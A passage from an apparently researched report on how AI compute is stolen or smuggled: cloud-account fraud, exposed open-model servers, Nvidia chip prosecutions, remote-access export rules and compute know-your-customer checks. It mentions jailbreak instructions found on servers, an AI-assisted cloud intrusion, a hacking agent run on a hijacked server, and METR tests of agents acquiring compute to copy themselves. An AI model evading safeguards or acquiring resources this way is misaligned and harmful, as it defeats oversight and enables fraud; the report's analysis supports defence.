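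In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court for allegedly reselling access to AI services, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the network, which the company calls Storm-2139, used other customers' credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services would do and resold the access. Microsoft says some members built the software and others supplied it to users, who often made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

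The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network relied on. Suspected members then wrote to Microsoft's lawyers, blaming one another. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. Its claims remain allegations in a civil case, and its announcement did not say how large the loss was. The network's users were getting harmful material out of closed models, so they did not need an open one.

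### Servers with no bill to watch

Open models have given thieves another source of computing power, because many people run one on their own machine and leave it reachable from the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported that China had a little over 30% of them. A stranger who finds one may be able to use the model for free while the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. The owner gets no itemised bill for the model's use, and so lacks the warning that stopped Ho.

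The total overstates the opportunity. More than a third of the servers appeared only once in the survey, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. The servers also tend to run small models. The most common size, found on 26% of them, was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, at least 200 times as many. Thousands of small machines in different homes and offices would be hard to combine into a system that can run K3.

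Some of the servers would still suit someone who wanted to run a modest agent. Just over 48% advertised that their models could use tools, and about 5,000 had high capability and an average uptime of 87%. The researchers found standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards on 201 servers. SentinelLABS treats that count as a minimum because the researchers could see only some of the instructions.

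The survey measured exposure but did not establish how many strangers were using these servers. To study that, researchers set up decoy servers and record the attacks on them. According to Techzine, Pillar Security, another security company, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, and traced them to an organised business that resold access. Software can generate sessions in bulk, so the count is better evidence of how hard people are looking for exposed servers than of how much computing power they have taken.

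### How much of the work was routine?

Once Ho and Parks had their accounts, much of the remaining work was clerical, such as asking for more capacity and answering awkward questions about money. A language model can write such messages, and an agent could in principle send them and keep track of the replies. Court papers don't record how the two men spent their hours, but the correspondence doesn't seem to have taken much time. The police count at least 40 occasions between November 2017 and January 2018 when Ho posed as the executive, or about three a week. Parks boasted in a video that he spent the first ten days of 2021 writing a script and "didn't work the rest of the year." A convicted fraudster's boast is poor evidence, but if it is even roughly true, an agent would have saved him very little time.

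Ho's scheme relied on two scarcer things, a wealthy man's identity and AWS's willingness to let a large debt build up under it. An agent might have written better excuses, but each excuse only gained him more time on an account that was already attracting attention. It also would not have helped with the evidence he left behind. Singapore's police went through his bank records and traced one of his user names to his social media accounts.

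The largest of these thefts cost between about $1 million and a little over $5 million each, but the losses built up at different speeds. Ho's theft from AWS averaged at least $56,000 a day and Parks's about $14,000 across his two providers, while LLMjacking cost more than $100,000 a day at its worst. At that rate, a victim who checks the bill monthly could lose $3 million before noticing. Thefts too small to trigger an alarm would probably never reach a court or a security firm's report, so nobody knows how common they are.

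An agent could matter more if it let one person manage many small thefts at once. Criminals already automate some of this. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* attributes about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts to Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based group that created them with automation and some help from AI, then sold them to other criminals. Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure and says this cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. These were ordinary user accounts, which are worth much less than a cloud account with a large credit limit. Sysdig reports that attackers in another case could start more than 500 mining machines every 20 seconds from a single compromised cloud account.

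An agent has to be compared with that sort of software and the cheap labour that runs it. It is most likely to do better at work that scripts do badly, such as understanding and sensibly answering an unexpected question from a provider.

### Has an AI agent done it?

No published case appears to show an AI agent, using an open or closed model, obtaining cloud accounts by fraud, dealing with the provider and maintaining access. Ho and Parks acted before such agents existed. AI has played other roles in more recent cases.

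The closest case to a theft by AI is a November 2025 break-in described in Brucato and Clark's *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026). According to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026), Brucato and Clark inferred that the intruder had AI help because of the comments and error handling in the code and how quickly it appeared. The inference is plausible, but a person pasting code from a chatbot could leave similar traces.

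The intruder then ran several AI models at the victim's expense, including open ones from DeepSeek and Meta. This doesn't show that an open model helped with the break-in, since those models were part of what the intruder took. According to SecurityBuzz's *Eight Minutes to Admin*, the intruder also failed five times to start a very powerful machine of the kind used for AI, then switched to a smaller one. Full control of a customer's account evidently doesn't guarantee access to the best hardware.

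Open models played a clearer part in a case from June 2026. Clark describes someone who used an exposed model server without permission to run a hacking agent for about 15 hours over two separate days. The software requested seven models by name, four of which were open, including an uncensored version of Meta's Llama. The agent attacked only practice targets on private networks, and Clark accepts that its purpose may have been legitimate, although the use of the server was not. Zenity Labs caught three other operators running hacking software or agents through its decoy servers between March and May.

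In these cases, a person took the computing power and the agent used it. In June, the agent's operator found the server and connected the agent to it. Strangers' servers could still supply the computing power a thief needs to get started, at least for the smaller models that most of those servers run.

The lack of a clear case is only moderately reassuring, because victims rarely see which model an intruder is using, or whether the intruder is using one at all. Sysdig could read the agent's instructions in June because they passed through a server it could observe. When it studied another break-in by an agent a month earlier, the model ran elsewhere, and the researchers saw only the agent's actions.

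## How have restricted AI chips reached barred buyers?

A stolen cloud account usually gives a thief computing power for days or weeks, until somebody notices the bill. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for months, so a company that can't lawfully buy them needs a longer-lasting supply. American law has barred many Chinese companies from buying such chips since October 2022. Prosecutors have since charged several groups with supplying these companies, and the court papers describe the work in some detail.

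### What the law restricts

The Commerce Department's licence requirement for advanced AI chips also covers the servers that contain them. It applies to exports to China (including Hong Kong), Macau and any other country under an American arms embargo, and to sales anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. It also covers re-exports, so a server that has lawfully reached Malaysia still needs a licence to go on to China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule from the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, names the five additional countries as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can still receive chips in those five countries without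 a licence if the exporter reports the sale.

The rule also covers chips that never enter a restricted country. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, an older but still widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them.

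These requirements took effect on November 19, 2026. The 90-day delay that Inquisitr reported applies only to data centres already serving such customers. Those data centres have until about February 17, 2027 to get a licence to continue doing so.

### The prosecutions

The smallest of the main cases involved Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a property deal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was living in Tampa on a student visa.

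According to the indictment, the group exported 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 newer H200s. Agents arrested all four defendants in November 2025. A year later, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described the claims about Janford as allegations.

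In Texas, the company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, have pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Wire China, citing Hsu's plea agreement, reports that he initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo, a large computer maker, for around $160 million. Lenovo says that it made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. The U.S. Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

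Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and was due to be sentenced on February 18, 2026, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, Yuan and Gong. The U.S. Department of Justice said in January 2026 that both were in custody awaiting further proceedings.

In a newer case, federal authorities have arrested Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer, and accused him of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes servers travelling from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then on to China. The case became public on October 1, 2026, and the accusations are untested.

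In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people connected with Supermicro, an American server maker: Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as though for its own use. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

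The spending was far larger than in the cloud frauds, at about $24 million a day. That is more than 400 times the rate at which Ho Jun Jia, the Singaporean who posed as a video-game executive, ran up his AWS bill. Even this understates the difference, because a server keeps working for years after delivery, while Ho got only temporary use of AWS's services.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, which China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes reports that he is under home detention in New York, must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and will be sentenced on September 8, 2027. His plea doesn't establish that the others are guilty. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according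 to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang is a fugitive. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says that the conspirators acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, and its customers. Shao allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed, helped coordinate shipments to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that one recipient was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.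 Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum sentence of 30 years, and he too is a fugitive.

Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed helped smuggle chips. But all three defendants are individuals, and no court has yet tested the claim about the company.

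Other cases suggest that the main ones aren't isolated. In a second case from March 2026, prosecutors charged two Americans and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told the trade magazine CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That statement covers only what Nvidia itself supplied, but the chips in the Liaw case were inside servers that another company had built and sold. EconoTimes reports that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 590 chips.

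### How much has got through?

Dennis counts eleven people charged in four American cases since November 2025, and about $974 million of diverted chips and servers. The dollar total adds four amounts that measure different things, as Dennis acknowledges in a note to the chart, so it is not a precise measure of the trade.

| Case | Amount counted | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $510 million | Servers allegedly sent to China in about three weeks |
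| Earthmade | $300 million | Alleged value of all the servers in the scheme |
| Hao Global | $160 million | Chips that the group exported or tried to export |
| Janford Realtor | $3.89 million | Money received from China |

The total includes chips in the Hao Global case that may never have left the United States, which makes it too high. But it is also too low because it covers only a few weeks of a scheme that allegedly began around October 2023. For Janford, it counts the money that reached the defendants but not the value of the supercomputers that agents stopped.

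Prosecutors cite wire transfers of about $176 million for Earthmade, over $50 million for Hao Global and $3.89 million for Janford. These payments total roughly $230 million, about half the $464 million that the same three cases contribute to Dennis's total. Payments are also an imperfect measure, since a buyer may pay in other ways or not pay in full, but using them for every case at least makes the figures comparable.

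In the March announcement about the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the intermediary bought, though headlines often report it as the value of the servers diverted. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" of these servers went to China, but they give a figure only for a period of weeks, when at least $510 million worth did. If the allegations are correct, the true amount could be anywhere between the two figures.

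Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators found, so they can't show the size of the whole trade. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers probably took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000.

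Hsu agreed to pay about $23,000 per chip. At that price, $974 million would buy some 43,000 chips, though the actual number would be lower because much of the money was for whole servers. If the institute's median is about right, the four cases together amount to less than a third of one year's smuggling. If the low end is right, prosecutors may have found a large part of the trade. This range is too wide to help much in judging whether enforcement is working. The estimate also covers a year before most of the prosecutions and before the new licence requirements in Southeast Asia.

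### What an AI could have drafted

Prosecutors describe a similar pattern in each of the main cases. A seemingly legitimate company buys the hardware, false papers conceal who will use it, and the goods pass through a third country on the way to China. John Eisenberg, head of the Justice Department's national security division, accused the Tampa defendants of "falsifying paperwork, creating fake contracts, and misleading U.S. authorities".

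Any capable language model could draft such documents, keep a false account consistent across months of orders, invoices and emails, and answer routine questions from a supplier's compliance staff. Most of this would hardly require an uncensored model. A statement that a company will use its servers in its own data centre is an ordinary business document, and the model doesn't have the facts needed to tell whether it is a lie. An open model's more practical attraction is that it leaves no drafts with an AI company for investigators to demand later.

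Hao Global is the best evidence that paperwork matters. Nicholas Ganjei, the federal prosecutor for southern Texas, described it as "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources", yet it agreed to a $160 million purchase. The supplier evidently relied on assurances that a small company could make up. A model might make it easier for a broker with little experience and few staff to produce such assurances.

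Even so, a model couldn't have given Hao Global its funding. The company and Hsu received more than $50 million from China, so somebody there was willing to trust them with the money. The Supermicro scheme needed far more, and Shao's alleged role included financing the purchases. Capital on this scale also weakens the case for AI as a substitute for labour, because clerks' wages would be trivial next to hundreds of millions of dollars of servers.

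Trusted contacts mattered at least as much. If the allegations are true, the Supermicro orders went through because a co-founder of the manufacturer and a manager in its Taiwan office wanted them to. The two knew brokers with Chinese customers, and executives at the intermediary who would sign false records. All of them risked prison, and each had to trust the others to keep quiet. An AI agent can write a persuasive message to a stranger, but it is hard to see how it would get a seat on a manufacturer's board or win the trust of someone who had one.

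Prosecutors also say that the intermediary used a logistics company to repack servers in unmarked boxes, and that the defendants placed thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses for inspectors to find. Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025, but according to the indictment, the real ones had already gone to China. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing replicas by hand. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

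The Houston group also needed a warehouse, where workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a brand that did not exist. None of this is work for software. Better documents might have delayed an inspection, but once inspectors arrived, somebody had to show them machines. (A check on the location of the chips themselves would not depend on what was standing in a warehouse.)

The physical work also produced some of the evidence. The cameras recorded Sun, and agents in the Tampa and Houston cases intercepted goods. An AI that wrote flawless end-user statements would not have changed those risks. It could replace a clerk who might later testify, but the people who could tell investigators the most in these cases were brokers and executives, whom a model would not replace.

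Court papers may overrepresent big, labour-intensive schemes, because these leave more evidence and attract more attention. Smaller smugglers may rely on one traveller, one seller and a few emails, so AI help with the emails would cover a larger share of the work. But the Tampa group was fairly small and still needed an American supplier, a front company and routes through two countries. For physical chips, a model would at most save an existing smuggler some office work.

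### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could lawfully rent advanced chips abroad instead of smuggling them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an explanation by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which held that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS repeated this view in 2014.

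Supplying chips to a Chinese-owned company abroad still required a licence, so the company could rent the machines but someone else had to own them. Morrison Foerster also warns that the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements. The government may therefore consider some rentals unlawful even though the companies involved believed they were lawful.

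The size of the rental business is unclear. When the Commerce Department announced the new rule, it gave no figure for the computing power that restricted users had obtained this way, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The department evidently judged the business large enough to be a security concern.

The alleged Supermicro, Hao Global and Janford smuggling schemes all ran while renting chips abroad was legal. Renting should have reduced the demand for smuggled chips, because a renter pays the market price, doesn't risk losing a shipment and can leave repairs to the data centre. Some buyers must therefore have wanted the machines inside China enough to accept the extra expense and trouble.

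The court papers don't explain why buyers wanted the chips in China instead of renting them abroad. A company may not want to send sensitive data to a foreign data centre, and an organisation with military ties would have even more reason to avoid one. Others may have expected Washington to end such rentals, as it has now partly done. Someone who already has the chips in China can keep using them whatever the rules on renting become.

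The Megaspeed case shows that the two routes can overlap. A cloud company has a legitimate reason to order thousands of chips, and until November it could rent them to Chinese customers without breaking export law. If prosecutors are right, some of the servers bought for Megaspeed went to China instead. A supplier reviewing such an order would have had to confirm that the buyer was a real cloud business and that the servers would stay where the buyer said they would.

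The new rule makes both routes harder. In a Los Angeles case, prosecutors said that shipments had left the United States with apparently valid papers for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries didn't need a licence at the time, but they do now unless the buyer is American. Large-scale rental to Chinese companies also needs a licence, except for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

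Some of the customers who lose access will presumably apply for licences, use Chinese chips or make do with less computing power. Others may turn to smugglers, which would raise the price of smuggled chips and attract more people to the trade. Others could keep renting under a false identity or for a falsely stated purpose. They would still need money and a company willing to act as the customer, but not replica servers, relabelled boxes or a warehouse. The deception would consist mostly of documents and correspondence, which a language model can produce, and its success would depend on how carefully the data centre checked them.

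## What do customer checks on compute buyers achieve?

Until recently, American data centres could largely decide how carefully to check their customers. The law has required banks to check theirs for decades, but Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that no law required American cloud companies to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. They proposed adapting the banks' checks to computing power, and parts of their design have since appeared in American rules and bills.

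### What a bank has to do

An American bank must establish who a new customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control it. For its own register of companies, the Treasury counts as a beneficial owner anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25% of the company. The bank then judges how risky its customers are, checks the riskier ones more closely and monitors accounts after opening them. It reports suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

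These duties achieved little at first. Egan and Heim recount that regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements for more than a decade after 1972, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some customers responded by splitting their payments to stay below $10,000 a day, the amount above which banks had to report them. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

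The system is also expensive. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, and criminals still hid behind shell companies, which exist on paper but do no business. To counter this, FinCEN set up a register in which companies would name their real owners from January 2024. But in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register now does little against American shell companies.

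### A check for the largest customers

To spare most cloud customers the check, Egan and Heim proposed applying it only to those using enough computing power to train a leading model, measured by the total number of calculations. Providers already bill by the hour for each chip, so they could work out this total without looking at a customer's data. Customers approaching the threshold would have to complete the check before crossing it.

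The provider would then collect proof that the company exists, the names of its directors, and the nationality, address and identity number of everyone who really owns it. It would check these against government registers and lists of restricted companies. Warning signs would include strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need.

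The customer would also state in general terms what it wanted the computing power for and whether it planned to rent any of it to others. The provider would then watch for use that didn't match this statement. For example, a customer that said it was running a finished model might show a pattern of use more typical of training a new one.

A customer could split a large project among several providers, so the providers would need to share warnings. A follow-up paper, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), suggests private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Two cloud companies could use it to discover that they share a customer near the threshold while keeping their other customers private. Sharing customer information among competitors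 can also raise antitrust problems, so the paper calls for government guidance on what the law allows.

The case for checking renters is stronger than the case for checking chip buyers in one respect, because a mistake at the first check can still be corrected. A cloud company can measure a customer's use every day and stop the service at any time, whereas a seller cannot switch off a chip or see how it is being used once it has left the country.

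The threshold would leave out nearly all the cloud theft that has reached the courts. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated US$50 million to train. Ho Jun Jia, who posed as a video-game executive, ran up about US$5.4 million of cloud services, roughly a ninth of that, and most LLMjacking involves even smaller sums. The checks are designed to find companies that train frontier models. Providers would still have to rely on their own credit checks and fraud teams to catch ordinary fraud.

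### What is binding and what is only proposed

American officials and lawmakers have since tried several versions of the idea, with very different legal force.

| Measure | What it does | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer rule (January 2024) | Makes American cloud companies identify their foreign customers | Proposed, apparently never made final |
| Conditions on chip licences (January 2026) | Make some Chinese chip buyers screen their own remote users | Binding on companies that export under such a licence |
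| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' remote use of restricted technology | Through the House, and still in a Senate committee in August |
| Cloud Security Act (June 2026) | Lets cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department | A bill before the House |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Requires a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Binding since November 19 |

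The 2024 proposal came closest to a bank-style check. It would have required every American cloud provider to keep a written, risk-based programme for identifying customers, and to report when foreign customers trained AI models that could help with cyberattacks, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). *Know Your Cloud Customer* (2024), a guide by Egan, Simon and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, explains that the Commerce Department could also have banned or restricted dealings with particular foreigners, or in whole jurisdictions, after finding that they had used American cloud services for cyberattacks.

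No final version appears to have followed. The duty to report AI training was based on an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an older order. Even if they had taken effect, the checks would have covered only foreign customers, so a provider would first have had to determine which customers were foreign. They would not have covered Charles Parks, the Nebraskan who took $3.5 million of cloud services.

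The January 2026 conditions came with a decision to consider licences to export some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. They made the Chinese buyer do some of the checking, which American officials would find hard to inspect.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control a foreigner's use of restricted technology over a network if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to the text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill itself doesn't ban any rental or require customer checks. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. A bill tracker, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still listed it in the Senate Banking Committee in August. Without a Senate vote, it lapses when this Congress ends on January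 3, 2027.

The Cloud Security Act is less demanding. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, describes the Act's reporting as voluntary. Voluntary reporting could help a provider that already has suspicions, but it wouldn't make an uninterested provider investigate its customers.

The November rule is therefore the main binding measure. It requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether companies or people from the restricted countries own any part of them, directly or indirectly. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) had already described such checks in February as what the government expected in exchange for access to controlled chips.

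The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that work as one system. Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. The licence requirement depends on what a company knows, but in export law "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company can't avoid the requirement by deliberately ignoring warning signs. The rule is interim, and the department is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

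The November threshold, equal to about 760 H100 chips, is far lower than the starting point that researchers Heim and Egan supported, which was the 2023 executive order's figure of 10^26 calculations. At 40% of their top speed, a plausible rate for training, those chips would need more than ten years to perform that many calculations. The November threshold also measures rented capacity, which a provider knows as soon as a customer signs the contract. To apply a threshold based on total calculations, the provider would have to add up the customer's use over months.

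### The dispute over renting

Supporters of controls think it makes no sense to ban a sale but allow a rental. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives much the same reason for the Commerce Department's November rule, describing it as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipments.

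The known rentals are well above the November rule's threshold. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites a press report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Chinese company Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips. A B200 scores about 36,000 on the measure the rule uses, so INF Tech had roughly seven times the threshold and Tencent about 45 times. Tan describes both arrangements as legal at the time. Other claims are still only suspicions, such as the one in McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, that the Singaporean company Megaspeed sold Chinese firms remote access to American chips.

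Heim and Egan supported customer checks but argued in 2023 against barring whole countries, because customers would move to less regulated providers and China would have more reason to build its own chips. They preferred to identify the large users, refuse those on the government's list of restricted companies, and keep the option of cutting off others later. They also suggested collecting totals for each region every six months, which might reveal a country's companies splitting up their work. The November rule goes further by restricting companies based on where they or their parent companies have their headquarters, though the department can still grant licences case by case.

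One objection is that the United States learns something by letting Chinese companies rent computing power. Tan notes that American law allows the government to collect intelligence on foreigners from American cloud providers, although nobody outside government can say how useful the results are. This is a better argument for leaving American data centres open to Chinese companies than for leaving foreign ones open. Tan thinks Chinese companies have probably preferred data centres outside the United States because the American government can see less there.

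The November rule happens to fit that distinction. It controls chips going to data centres abroad, but not sales to American companies inside the United States, because those aren't exports. Tan warned in May that closing only the foreign route would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. If they do, the government may gain some insight into their work, but they will still have the computing power. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department close that route too.

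Critics also expect American companies to lose business because of the checks. Foreign data centres might buy Chinese chips to avoid the checks, and their governments may resent American rules about who can use data centres in their countries. China has few advanced chips to export at the moment, so losing sales to Chinese chipmakers is more of a risk in later years than in 2027. Retaliation could come sooner. When the United States widened its export controls in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets. The two sides later agreed a truce.

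The cost of the checks depends heavily on the threshold. Egan and Heim expected it to be low because their threshold would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. They thought more developers would reach it as training runs grew. Many more companies rent the equivalent of 760 H100s, and a provider has to check who owns each one to find out whether the rule applies. The banks' experience suggests that providers will do this thoroughly only if they expect penalties. Tan reports that government auditors already consider the Bureau of Industry and Security stretched by the checks on hardware alone.

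Some checks intrude on customers' privacy more than others. Providers already need to count chip-hours for billing, so this check reveals nothing extra. Finding out what a customer is computing is more intrusive, and some cloud services use "confidential computing" to make it technically impossible for the provider. Customers pay for that protection for legitimate reasons, such as keeping valuable models or medical data private.

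### What generative AI changes

Generative AI makes it cheaper to produce a convincing fake identity document or a photograph of a person who doesn't exist. The best official evidence comes from banks, which have to report suspected fraud. In November 2024, FinCEN issued an alert saying that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes (images, audio or video that AI has created or altered) since 2023, often in connection with false identity documents.

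The alert described an increase but gave no total. Some of the increase may have come from banks paying more attention, and FinCEN asked them to label such reports from then on, which would raise later counts whether or not the fraud grew. Banks also report only what they suspect, so the most convincing forgeries are missing from their reports. The alert is two years old, and image generators have improved since.

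Identity fraud was already common before image generators became widely available in 2022. FinCEN linked about 1.6 million of the reports it received for 2021 to identity, 42% of that year's total, and they described $212 billion of suspicious activity. These reports cover suspicions, many of which may have been mistaken, and the dollar amount doesn't measure losses. Even so, fraudsters could evidently get false identities without AI, as Ho did in 2017. AI probably affects the price and number of attempts more than whether an attempt is possible.

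None of this evidence concerns buyers of computing power. Cloud providers have no general duty to file such reports, so there is no comparable count for them. It is also unclear how much an open text model that can run an agent adds, because image generators are separate tools that people could obtain without it. An agent would help by managing many applications at once. Evaluators test separately how well agents cope with identity checks.

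### What a convincing document leaves untouched

Checks on compute buyers cover who the customer is, who owns or pays for it, and what it does with the machines. Forged documents mainly help a customer lie about who it is, as Ho did. A provider can rely less on documents by confirming the customer's identity with someone it already has reason to trust.

Ownership is harder to establish, even when every document is genuine. Hao Global, the Texan company that agreed to buy $160 million of chips, legally existed. Its correct registration wouldn't have revealed that more than $50 million was coming from China. Better forgeries make little difference to this problem. The useful evidence is the source of the money, which is why Egan and Heim treat unclear funding as a warning sign. Banks are better placed than data centres to see where a buyer's money comes from.

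A customer's stated purpose is only a claim, whether a person or a model wrote it. The provider's own measurements are harder to falsify because the customer doesn't produce them. They show how many chips the customer uses, how long it uses them and how they are connected. These tend to differ between training a model and running one, though Egan and Heim concede that the difference isn't always clear, since both can take a lot of computing power.

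The November rule makes this weakness more important by exempting commercial recommender systems. A data centre that relies on the exemption has to know both what its customer is computing and how much, but it can learn only the amount from the bill.

Measuring use is also the only one of these checks that helps when a thief takes over an honest customer's account. The customer's identity and ownership details are still correct, but the account may suddenly start running AI models that its owner has never used. AWS could also see how much Ho was using, which no forged document could have hidden.

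## Can agents obtain compute in tests?

Evaluators have tested agents on several steps a fraudulent cloud customer has to take, including passing a simple identity check. They designed most of these tests with runaway AI in mind, and none involves buying physical chips.

### Four simple agents in 2023

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran an early set of these tests. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), four simple agents each attempted the same 12 tasks. Three were built on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. METR was worried about an AI system that could earn money, spend it on computing power and install copies of itself there, and it chose tasks it thought would all be easier than that.

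The agents succeeded in 9 of their 48 runs, all on four simple tasks: finding a password in a file system, making a phone call and looking up information on two websites. No agent completed either of the two tasks that required a rented cloud server, even though METR supplied the cloud account. The best attempt stalled soon after starting a server. The agents often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, so METR gave them ready-made accounts for most tasks.

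When a model refused a task, METR's testers overrode the refusal, partly to learn what a model might do if people retrained it to be malicious. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to what an uncensored model could have done in 2023, which was very little. But METR warned that its results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

### What RepliBench measured

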